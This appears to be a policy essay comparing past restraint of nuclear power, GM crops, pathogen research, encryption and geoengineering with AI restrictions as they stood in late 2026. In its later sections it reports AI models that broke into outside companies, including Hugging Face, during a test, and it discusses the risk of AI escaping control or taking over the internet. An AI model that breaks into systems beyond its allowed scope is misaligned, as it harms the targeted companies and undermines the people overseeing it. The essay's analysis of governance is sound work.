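It is much harder to say how far regulation caused this. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, but the detailed cost data do not support so large a figure. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering services and site supervision. They also found that direct interference by safety staff accounted for about 30 percent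 of the cost increase over four decades for one safety-critical part, the containment building. Poor management also contributed. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials. But regulation contributed indirectly to some of these problems, since builders had to redo work when the rules changed, so 30 percent probably understates its full effect.

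Reactor costs were rising and projects were being cancelled before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute cites a 190 percent cost increase among 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Koomey and colleagues report that 40 percent of American project cancellations also came before it.

Delay itself was expensive. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* A builder who spends evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r* has by the end paid the construction cost multiplied by

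$$\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 7 percent, interest adds about 20 percent to the cost over five years and 70 percent over fourteen. Slow licensing can therefore make a plant unprofitable even if the regulator never refuses a permit.

With few new orders, engineers also had fewer chances to try new designs. China's experimental molten salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows a 7-megawatt American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. In most of the other countries Lang studied, costs began rising one to five years after they did in the United States, and Lang suspects American influence. South Korea, where a single utility builds and runs all the plants, reported steadily falling costs, but no independent body has audited its figures.

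The United States is now trying to make new nuclear reactors easier to approve. Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a presidential order, criticises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm that this caution causes, and gives it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The order cites AI's need for electricity as one reason for the change. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade.

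### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe in 1996, just after mad cow disease had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. The EU approved 18 GM plant varieties before October 1998, according to Reuters' *Chronology of EU's ban on gene crops and foods* (2004), and then none for over five years. No law imposed this moratorium. New crops needed support from enough member states, and in June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared they would block them.

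The moratorium ended in May 2004 with the approval of a sweet corn, but only as food; The Scientist reported that European farmers still could not plant it. Only one GM crop has a valid approval for planting today, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810. Meunier (2024), in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, explains that its 1998 approval should have expired after ten years but remains valid until the Commission decides on a renewal request from 2007. Eighteen member states have asked to keep the maize out of all or part of their territory.

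Importing GM crops into the EU is much easier than getting permission to grow them there. In December 2025 the EU approved one new GM maize and renewed three other approvals, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025). The crops may be used for food and animal feed, but European farmers may not grow them. The member states did not reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission decided alone, according to ISAAA's *EU Authorizes and Renews Importation of Four GM Crops*.

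The restraint did affect research. The number of GM field trials in the EU fell by almost 80 percent between 1998 and 2003, and The Scientist's *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* cites legal uncertainty as one important reason. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90 percent of their maize, soybean and cotton land. Europe held back its own companies for almost three decades while the technology developed elsewhere.

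Protest probably helped bring about the moratorium. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the chance of a moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is an informed guess, because Harrison spent only a few hours on each of several historical cases.

### Pauses in genetic and pathogen research

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the hazard of each experiment. The US government turned these into guidelines in 1976 and soon relaxed them. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

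The pause gave biologists time to write safety rules and barely slowed the field. It did not stop Soviet scientists from continuing such experiments. The Soviet government had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then for about two decades secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers.

In January 2012, influenza researchers suspended work on making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, initially for 60 days, and resumed it a year later. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It replaced this pause with case-by-case review in December 2017 and let two H5N1 projects resume in 2019. Concern about this research continued, and the 2026 ban on funding the most dangerous experiments has no end date.

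### Encryption

American officials had long classed encryption as a munition because they wanted to keep reading foreign messages. This policy was manageable while governments and a few large firms were the main users. But in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Other researchers soon found a practical method, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that anyone could copy.

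For much of the 1990s American companies could export mass-market software easily only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. The 128-bit version sold to Americans therefore had

$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{40}} = 2^{88} \approx 3\times10^{26}$$

times as many possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to buy elsewhere, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

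The government had meanwhile proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls but let police with a court order listen in. It dropped the plan in 1996 after protests from companies, scientists and civil liberties groups. That year a court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in his free-speech case against the licence rules. In January 2000 the government removed most controls on retail and open-source encryption.

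The controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they probably delayed its everyday use by some years, because companies found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere. In 2015 researchers found that, because of the controls, many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could by then break cheaply. The NSA's reported request in 2026 to pause cryptography research at least came before anyone had published the new methods.

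### Geoengineering

Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit by mid-century at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. These estimates are rough, and the particles might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. Still, the estimated benefit exceeds the cost by so much that the lack of even small experiments needs explaining.

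Much of the restraint on geoengineering research came from scientists' own norms. Before 2006, they published only one or two papers on the subject a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prizewinner in chemistry, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained very rare, partly because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and funding agencies listen to them.

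Campaigners helped stop some of the rest. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in opposing a Harvard balloon test that would not have released any particles. Harvard suspended the test within weeks and abandoned the project in 2024. Harrison thinks public pressure made that outcome 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. Harrison's estimate for a British experiment cancelled in 2012 is only 10 to 30 points, because the lead scientist attributed the cancellation to a conflict of interest, as some of the engineers had applied for a patent on related technology.

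This restraint partly sustains itself, because opponents say that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, and showing that would require experiments. It may be weakening, though. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, agreed to fund several small outdoor tests.

### What separates long restraint from short

Resistance to nuclear power, geoengineering and the planting of GM crops in Europe has lasted for decades. The recombinant DNA pause ended in months, and the encryption controls collapsed within about ten years of encryption reaching a mass market. Six features might explain the difference.

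| Feature | Nuclear power | GM crops in Europe | Geoengineering | Recombinant DNA | Mass-market encryption | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Data centres only |
| Few builders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Progress needs deployment | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Regulators blamed for harm but not for delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first | No | Partly |
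| Benefits hard for the builder to capture | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Little military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Five cases can't show which of six features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. For example, a technology that needs a huge plant will usually have few builders and visible sites. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, which could bias the entries. It therefore helps to ask how each feature would make a technology easier or harder to restrict.

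Blame is probably the most underrated. Suppose that approving a product brings a benefit *B* and a chance *p* of a harm *H*. Society gains from approval if *B* exceeds *pH*. A regulator who gets credit for only a fraction *k* of the benefit, but takes the full blame for harm, will approve only if

$$kB > pH$$

If *k* is one tenth, the benefit has to be more than ten times the expected harm. AI Impacts gives the example of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested by slower methods. Lang estimates that continued nuclear growth could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing coal and gas. That figure is the upper end of a generous calculation, but even a small fraction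 of those deaths would be terrible, and no nuclear regulator has lost a job over them. With encryption, the pressure was to loosen restrictions, because software companies knew which sales they were losing and lobbied hard to get them back.

Few companies lobby for a technology when it is hard to charge for its benefits. A cooler climate would benefit everyone, so no company can charge for it. Owners of nuclear plants can sell electricity, but nobody pays them for the cleaner air.

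The effect of military value is clearest in the contrast between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Both depend on the same physics, scarce materials and large, visible sites, yet governments that let their reactor programmes decline kept their weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. Military stockpiles contained about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

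Governments did accept some limits on nuclear weapons. The world's arsenals held about 70,000 warheads in 1986, several times the present number, and no country has tested a bomb as powerful as the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961. But these limits left each nuclear power able to destroy its enemies, and a state will more readily give up excess weapons than give up a type of weapon entirely.

### Frontier AI before and after release

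Before its release, a frontier model resembles a nuclear plant in some ways, because a few companies train such models in large data centres full of specialised chips. An inspector can find the building but may struggle to tell what happens inside, since, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre that trains a new model can look much like one that updates a search engine. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the model is more like free encryption software, which export officials could not recall.

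AI also pays back sooner than a reactor. A utility may wait more than a decade for its first dollar of revenue, while a developer can train a model in months and sell it soon afterwards. At 7 percent interest, a three-month delay adds less than 2 percent to the cost of the investment. The developer also loses three months' use of its chips, or 5 percent of a five-year lease. A delay would have to be far longer to make frontier AI uneconomic in the way that slow construction hurt nuclear power.

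Nuclear engineers needed customers to learn how to build more cheaply, whereas AI developers need them mainly for revenue. AI Impacts was very uncertain how far limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI, and the growth of developers' internal use since then gives more reason to doubt that these limits would.

An official who approved an AI model that helped a terrorist would be in serious trouble. But an official who delayed a model could also be blamed, because many American politicians fear losing a race with China. Nuclear regulators were rarely blamed for delays until the 2025 order accused them of "throttling" the industry.

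Partial restraint may also achieve less against some AI dangers. Halving the number of reactors roughly halves the nuclear waste, but a single AI system that escaped human control might be enough for a catastrophe. Many non-existential harms are more like the waste. If half as many employers use a biased hiring tool, it will probably harm fewer people. A government concerned about such bias can therefore reduce it by restricting the tool's use, without restricting frontier development.

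### Could ordinary institutions keep AI back for decades?

Heninger thinks that writers who fear only a worldwide police state could enforce a long pause on AI greatly underrate ordinary regulation. These writers argue that research would move to lenient countries and that better algorithms would eventually let people build advanced AI on a home computer. In the 45 years after 1978, the United States built few nuclear plants as an existing agency kept adding requirements, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 how few plants would be built might have predicted a war or an economic collapse.

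Heninger gives several reasons why AI might follow the same path. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and a cluster destroyed by regulation usually doesn't reappear abroad. Preventing an invention is also easier than preventing copies, because imitators already know that it works. Frontier AI depends on chips from very few companies, and algorithms would also improve much more slowly if a long pause drove away money and talent. Most of Heninger's evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and he admits there is far less for a pause of 1,000 years. He also accepts that most technologies face no ban and that successful bans took a concerted effort.

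The argument about clusters is strongest when the restrained country leads the field. When the United States stopped building reactors, the leading nuclear industry lost its home market, and progress slowed in many other countries. Europe did not lead in GM crops, so the main developers could continue in America despite the European moratorium. By this reasoning, American restrictions on AI would matter far more than European ones, but China is now much closer to the frontier than any rival was to the American nuclear industry in its early years.

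Heninger's view of the incentives is less convincing now. In 2023 he could reasonably say that policymakers had heard only promises about AI's economic value, like the hype around other technologies. AI companies' sales have since made that value much harder to dismiss. Useful algorithms also need less hardware than his argument suggests, as Barnett's catalogue of innovations showed.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view in his book *The Coming Wave*. He argues that technologies with uses across the whole economy always spread eventually, as the printing press did even in the Ottoman Empire, which had none until 1727. Harrison replies that a temporary restraint can still be valuable. The Ottoman delay lasted more than two and a half centuries, and people who want time to make AI safe would settle for a much shorter one. Harrison adds that individual tinkerers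 developed many of Suleyman's examples, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI. These companies are easier to find, but they also have more money to spend on resisting regulation.

A more basic difficulty is that AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases chosen because someone had a large incentive and held back. Such a list can prove that restraint is possible, but measuring how common it is would also require counting the tempting technologies that went ahead. The list may also miss some cases of restraint, because people forget things that nobody built. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, and the Soviet Union gave up on an early computer network called OGAS. But many such projects ended because of cost and bureaucratic rivalry, which makes them poor evidence of what safety concerns can achieve.

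Nuclear weapons offer a fairer sample, because historians have tried to count every programme, including the failures. States undertook or seriously considered between 31 and 38 of them, and ten countries eventually built a bomb. The share that stopped short was therefore between

$$\frac{31-10}{31} \approx 68\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{38-10}{38} \approx 74\%$$

Most countries have refrained from building nuclear weapons, despite the weapons' enormous power. Sweden, for example, could have built one by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968 because of the cost, doubts about its military value and public opposition. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, kept improving their weapons. If AI followed this pattern, most countries would do without frontier models of their own while the United States and China continued to build them, and the most advanced models would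 arrive no later than they otherwise would.

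## Why some restrictions last and others are lifted

The American controls on AI chips have lasted more than four years, while the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. The table compares nine restrictions on AI as they stood in early December 2026.

| Restriction | Motive | Stage | Imposed | Changed | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | Military rivalry | Chips | October 2022 | Loosened and tightened several times, most recently tightened in November 2026 | Lost sales in one direction, evasion in the other |
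| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Privacy | Release | 31 March 2023 | Lifted 28 April 2023 | OpenAI changed its service |
| Reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Training | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | New president |
| Colorado's first AI Act | Discrimination | Use | Signed May 2024 | Replaced May 2026 | Cost to companies, a lawsuit, federal pressure |
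| EU rules for high-risk uses | Discrimination, safety | Use | August 2024 | Postponed July 2026 | Late standards, high costs |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Military rivalry | Chips and model weights | January 2025 | Dropped May 2025 | New president, protests from industry and allies |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Release and internal use | January 2026 | Unchanged | |
| Commerce Department order against Anthropic | Hacking | Release and internal use | 12 June 2026 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | Tighter safeguards |
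| New York's data-centre moratorium | Power, water, local costs | Data centres | July 2026 | Unchanged | |

Colorado's Act, the EU's high-risk rules and most of the Diffusion Rule lost their force before companies had to comply with them. Lawmakers delay enforcement so that companies can prepare, but opponents can use the delay to lobby. Companies can already estimate their costs at that stage, but no one would miss the rule yet because no one has benefited from it. The June order took effect within hours, so its opponents had no time to lobby against it first.

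The cases show several ways a restriction can end. But nine well-known cases are not a representative sample, and the rules in California and New York are too new to count as durable.

### Why governments lift restrictions

Some restrictions end because the specific hazard goes away, or appears to. Italy let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Companies can make such fixes only if officials have objected to a particular fault. No patch could prove that AI will never escape human control, so a restriction based on that fear would have no obvious end date. It is also harder to impose because the fear is vague.

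Other restrictions weaken because they cost a government's own industry too much. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes how France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy 18 months later in opposing binding rules for such models. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The final Act still put duties on general-purpose models, so the industry's pressure only partly succeeded.

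A new government may also disagree with the old one. Executive orders are especially easy to undo, since the next president can revoke them with a signature. Kraus thinks Trump's return to office was a major reason why democracies paid less attention to AI safety in 2025, but points out that France had changed course well before that. Politicians can also change their minds without an election. Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

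Finally, a rival may catch up, which leaves the restriction with drawbacks and little benefit. None of the nine cases is a clear example, although this is largely what happened to the American controls on encryption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 because they had spurred Chinese competitors. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Huang and the commentators have an interest in discouraging controls, but Huawei's progress gives their argument some support.

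These threats add up. Suppose that a rule faces three independent threats, and that each of them alone would leave it an even chance of surviving for four years. Its chance of surviving all three for *t* years is

$$P(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3t/4}$$

which falls to one half after only 16 months. The numbers are invented, but a rule on domestic companies that a president can revoke is in roughly this position.

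### What keeps a restriction in place

Restrictions last longer when the people they hurt are foreigners. Chinese developers can't vote in American elections, and American developers gain from having weaker competitors. But the chip controls also hurt Nvidia, a very large American company, and they have been least stable where its sales were at stake, as Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200 chips showed.

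A restriction is also more likely to last if an agency is responsible for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has staff who process licences, look for evasion and draft the next version of the rules, so the chip controls survived a change of president that ended the reporting duties for training runs. An agency can survive a change in political priorities by redefining its job. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as Kraus notes, was given the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. A year later the two agencies were jointly testing Kimi K3's hacking ability.

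Officials have a reason to renew restrictions when a hazard is growing. The June order lasted only 18 days, but reviews of models before release have continued because each new generation is better at hacking. Although restrictions on particular models have been short, the NSA's access to unreleased ones has grown, so government control has become more durable than the length of individual orders suggests.

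### Futerman's three routes to slower AI

In 2025, the researcher Gideon Futerman set out three political routes to slowing AI, so the events of 2026 can be used to test his ideas. He used "slowing" for any outcome in which superintelligence arrives later than it would by default. The delay could come from company safety policies, or even from a decision not to speed up.

1. **General worries.** People who dislike AI for different reasons form a coalition, and politicians respond with rules that burden developers. Futerman expected fear of unemployment to matter most, with child safety, deepfakes, privacy and fraud adding to it.
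2. **Existential risk.** Leaders become convinced that AI could destroy humanity. An alarming event, a persuasive demonstration or the personal fears of a president might convince them.
3. **National security.** Officials conclude that superintelligence would threaten their country whoever built it, even their own government. They then seek a verified treaty, or deter other countries from building it by threatening sabotage.

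Which route is open depends on securitisation, in which leaders persuade others to treat an issue as a matter of national survival, justifying exceptional measures. Futerman thinks strong securitisation would close the first route, because governments override even serious domestic concerns when they believe the nation's survival is at stake. It would also endanger the second, because officials would come to see China, rather than AI, as the threat.

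His historical example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States and the Soviet Union both understood how destructive nuclear weapons were, but neither would accept the other's terms. Futerman also gives a counterexample, the 1972 treaty in which the two countries limited their missile defences for reasons of national security.

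He therefore argues that a government with a partial understanding of advanced AI is more dangerous than one with almost none. A government with almost no understanding may regulate AI because voters complain about it. One that fully understands it may see that nobody can safely win the race. But a government that understands only the military advantage will want to develop advanced AI first, so safety falls before it rises as governments learn more.

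### How the three routes looked in 2026

The coalition based on general worries about AI did form, most visibly in the local votes and bans against data centres. So far, though, power bills and local construction have produced more restrictions than unemployment, which Futerman expected to bring people together. He also worried that a movement led by workers would restrict the use of AI but not its development, opening a large gap between companies' internal models and their public ones. That gap has opened, but security concerns and the companies' own caution did more to cause it than workers did.

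President Trump securitised AI, at least in his speeches. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Local limits on data centres went ahead anyway, and Trump's order on state AI laws exempted most state rules on data-centre infrastructure. Securitisation may still have been weak, as Futerman could reply, but his theory needs a measure of securitisation that doesn't depend on whether restrictions pass. Otherwise he could explain any outcome by saying that securitisation was stronger or weaker than it looked.

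Futerman's description of partial awareness closely fits Trump's public position. The president treated AI as decisive in the contest with China but dismissed the danger from AI itself, saying, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes that each country sees the other as the problem, as Futerman feared.

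The administration's conduct fits less well. On 14 September Trump called the push for a slowdown a hoax. Less than two weeks later he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). President Biden had already reached a narrower agreement with Xi on nuclear decisions. Some cooperation is evidently possible despite rivalry and only partial awareness.

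The claim that partial awareness is the most dangerous condition is much harder to test, because nobody can observe how likely a catastrophe was in a year when none happened. Futerman also concedes that "awareness" combines several things, including whether leaders believe superintelligence is possible, how much they prioritise it and whom they regard as the threat. A government could advance on one of these and go backwards on another, so it might never pass through the stages he describes.

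Futerman wanted people in Washington to distinguish the general technology race from the race to superintelligence, because a government might give up the second while still competing in the first. The White House has made that distinction harder to draw. At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An official who wants to ban superintelligence now has to explain that the ban wouldn't cover chatbots.

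Efforts to restrict AI on national security grounds have made the least progress. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they see AI as valuable for global competition. The closest thing to a restraint on development for national security reasons is the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research, which covered only one subject. Futerman had predicted that officials worried about misuse would struggle to resist the idea that only a good actor with AI can stop a bad one. OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument when they defended the cryptography research as a way to give defenders time.

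### Two warning shots with different targets

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that draws political attention to a danger before the worst happens. Futerman thinks such an event would help only if people saw increasingly advanced AI as the danger. If they blamed terrorists, China or careless users, supporters of faster development could argue that their own side needed better AI. He adds that the event doesn't have to be good evidence for existential risk, since governments have often reacted to nuclear accidents out of proportion to the danger. It matters more which explanation people have already heard and who offers the most convincing one in the first days and weeks.

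Two events in the summer of 2026 allow a rough comparison. In June, officials worried that somebody could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking, so the government restricted who could use the model. In July, the danger came from the models themselves, when OpenAI's models broke into outside companies during a test. The responses this time concerned development. OpenAI paused its training, and within days members of Congress introduced two bills that would let officials suspend dangerous models.

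The direction of these responses supports Futerman, but their strength doesn't. The fear of hackers led to a binding order on the same model within days of its release, whereas the July incident had produced no federal law by December. Officials can use existing export law to block a customer, but they would probably need a new statute to stop a training run for fear of the model itself. They therefore had less legal power to respond to the July incident, even though it was the better warning shot.

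The July incident changed the debate among experts. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says a series of incidents and researchers' warnings moved self-improving AI to the centre of public discussion. He still thinks AI companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Part of the problem may be that a break-in at a software company frightens few people outside the industry. By contrast, around 140,000 people left their homes after the Three Mile Island accident, although it caused no immediate deaths either.

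### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the July incident, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures on its website. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems.

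They want the US government to back international work on technical methods and "governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They leave open when anyone should use this ability to slow down, and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they do not call for a stop or a pause.

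An earlier open letter, from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The employees' narrower request could attract people who opposed a ban, including executives of the companies that a ban would stop. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the request's wording and that Sam Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

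On 12 September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for companies to jointly slow down and accept outside scrutiny, and for common standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China. Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Garekar writes that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement.

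Governments were much less receptive. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Washington and Beijing thus each suspected that a slowdown would help the other side. Ashley Gold, writing for Semafor, nevertheless considered the White House unusually isolated in rejecting ground rules (2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). At the summit, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

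David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and he told them to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. His suspicion is a fair reason to examine any proposal closely. *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度*, an article republished by Huxiu (2026), also notes that regulation could strengthen the leading companies, but adds that the signatories have real evidence of growing risk.

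The second objection does not address the statement's main argument that no company or country wants to slow down while its competitors continue. Anthropic did later postpone pre-training on its own, but the modelled delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days.

By December, governments had taken some steps that resemble the "governance tools" in the statement. Before the November summit, Bessent said the United States and China would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies in October. But none of these measures limits how fast anyone may train a model, or gives one country a way to check that another has slowed down.

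The international design addresses two of the usual reasons for lifting a restriction. If every leading country accepted the same limit, no rival could catch up by ignoring it, and no government would be burdening only its own companies. The design offers less protection against elections, because a future US president could withdraw from the agreement, as Trump did from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal.

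### Do narrower rules lead to stronger ones?

Someone who fears extinction from AI has to decide whether to support rules about hacking, weapons or discrimination in the meantime. Such rules could make it easier to pass stronger ones later, or they could use up the political will to pass stronger rules.

The testing institutes are the best evidence that narrower rules help. A government worried about hackers needs people who can run a frontier model safely and measure what it does. The same people can test whether a model tries to escape control, and they are hard to assemble in an emergency. The shared testing methods that Bessent described could also make a later agreement easier, since the two countries would at least be measuring the same things.

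Early restrictions also provide legal models for later ones. The June order showed that the Commerce Department could restrict a company's internal use of a model in a single evening. Because the department withdrew the order before any court had settled whether it was lawful, the order is mainly a precedent for what officials may attempt. The FRONTIER Act shows more clearly how a response to one risk can lead to broader powers, because a hacking incident prompted the bill, which would also let officials suspend development.

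Reporting duties could provide earlier warning of dangerous behaviour by AI, but they fell short in the most important incident so far, the break-in at Hugging Face. As McCandlish pointed out, the compute threshold left the break-in outside regulation. The public learned about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

There is some evidence that politicians who pass a modest rule will then ask for more. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), asking AI companies to agree with one another on a framework for pacing development. They said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But these lawmakers already cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues, so their letter is weak evidence of what ordinary legislators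 will do.

Narrower rules can also hinder broader ones. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and move on, which people sometimes call regulatory fatigue. The FRONTIER Act would go further by closing off the state and federal alternatives to its own emergency power. If that power proved too narrow, Congress would have to act again.

A rule may also restrict the wrong stage of AI development. Limits on release, for example, apply too late if the danger comes from automated research inside the companies. A government may also become less willing to restrict the technology as it gains access to it. The NSA began examining models because it feared what they could do, but an intelligence agency that uses the best models for its own work has less reason to want a pause.

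Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in front of their homes. Only 17 percent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. But when Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of this research in 1983, they found mixed evidence, with some experiments finding the opposite effect.

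The opposite sequence can work too. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found in 1975 that people were more likely to do a moderate favour after they had refused a very large one. California's history looks more like this, since Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 before signing SB 53. However, findings about individuals may not apply to legislatures, and lobbying or a change in public opinion could explain either sequence.

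Some critics of existential-risk campaigns argue that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater.

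This is good evidence that the public can hold both concerns at once, at least when answering a survey. It suggests that campaigners don't have to hide one concern to gain support for the other. It doesn't show whether the two compete for legislators' limited time. A member of Congress who spends a year negotiating a law on chatbots and children has less time to work on rules for automated AI research, even if voters are worried about both.
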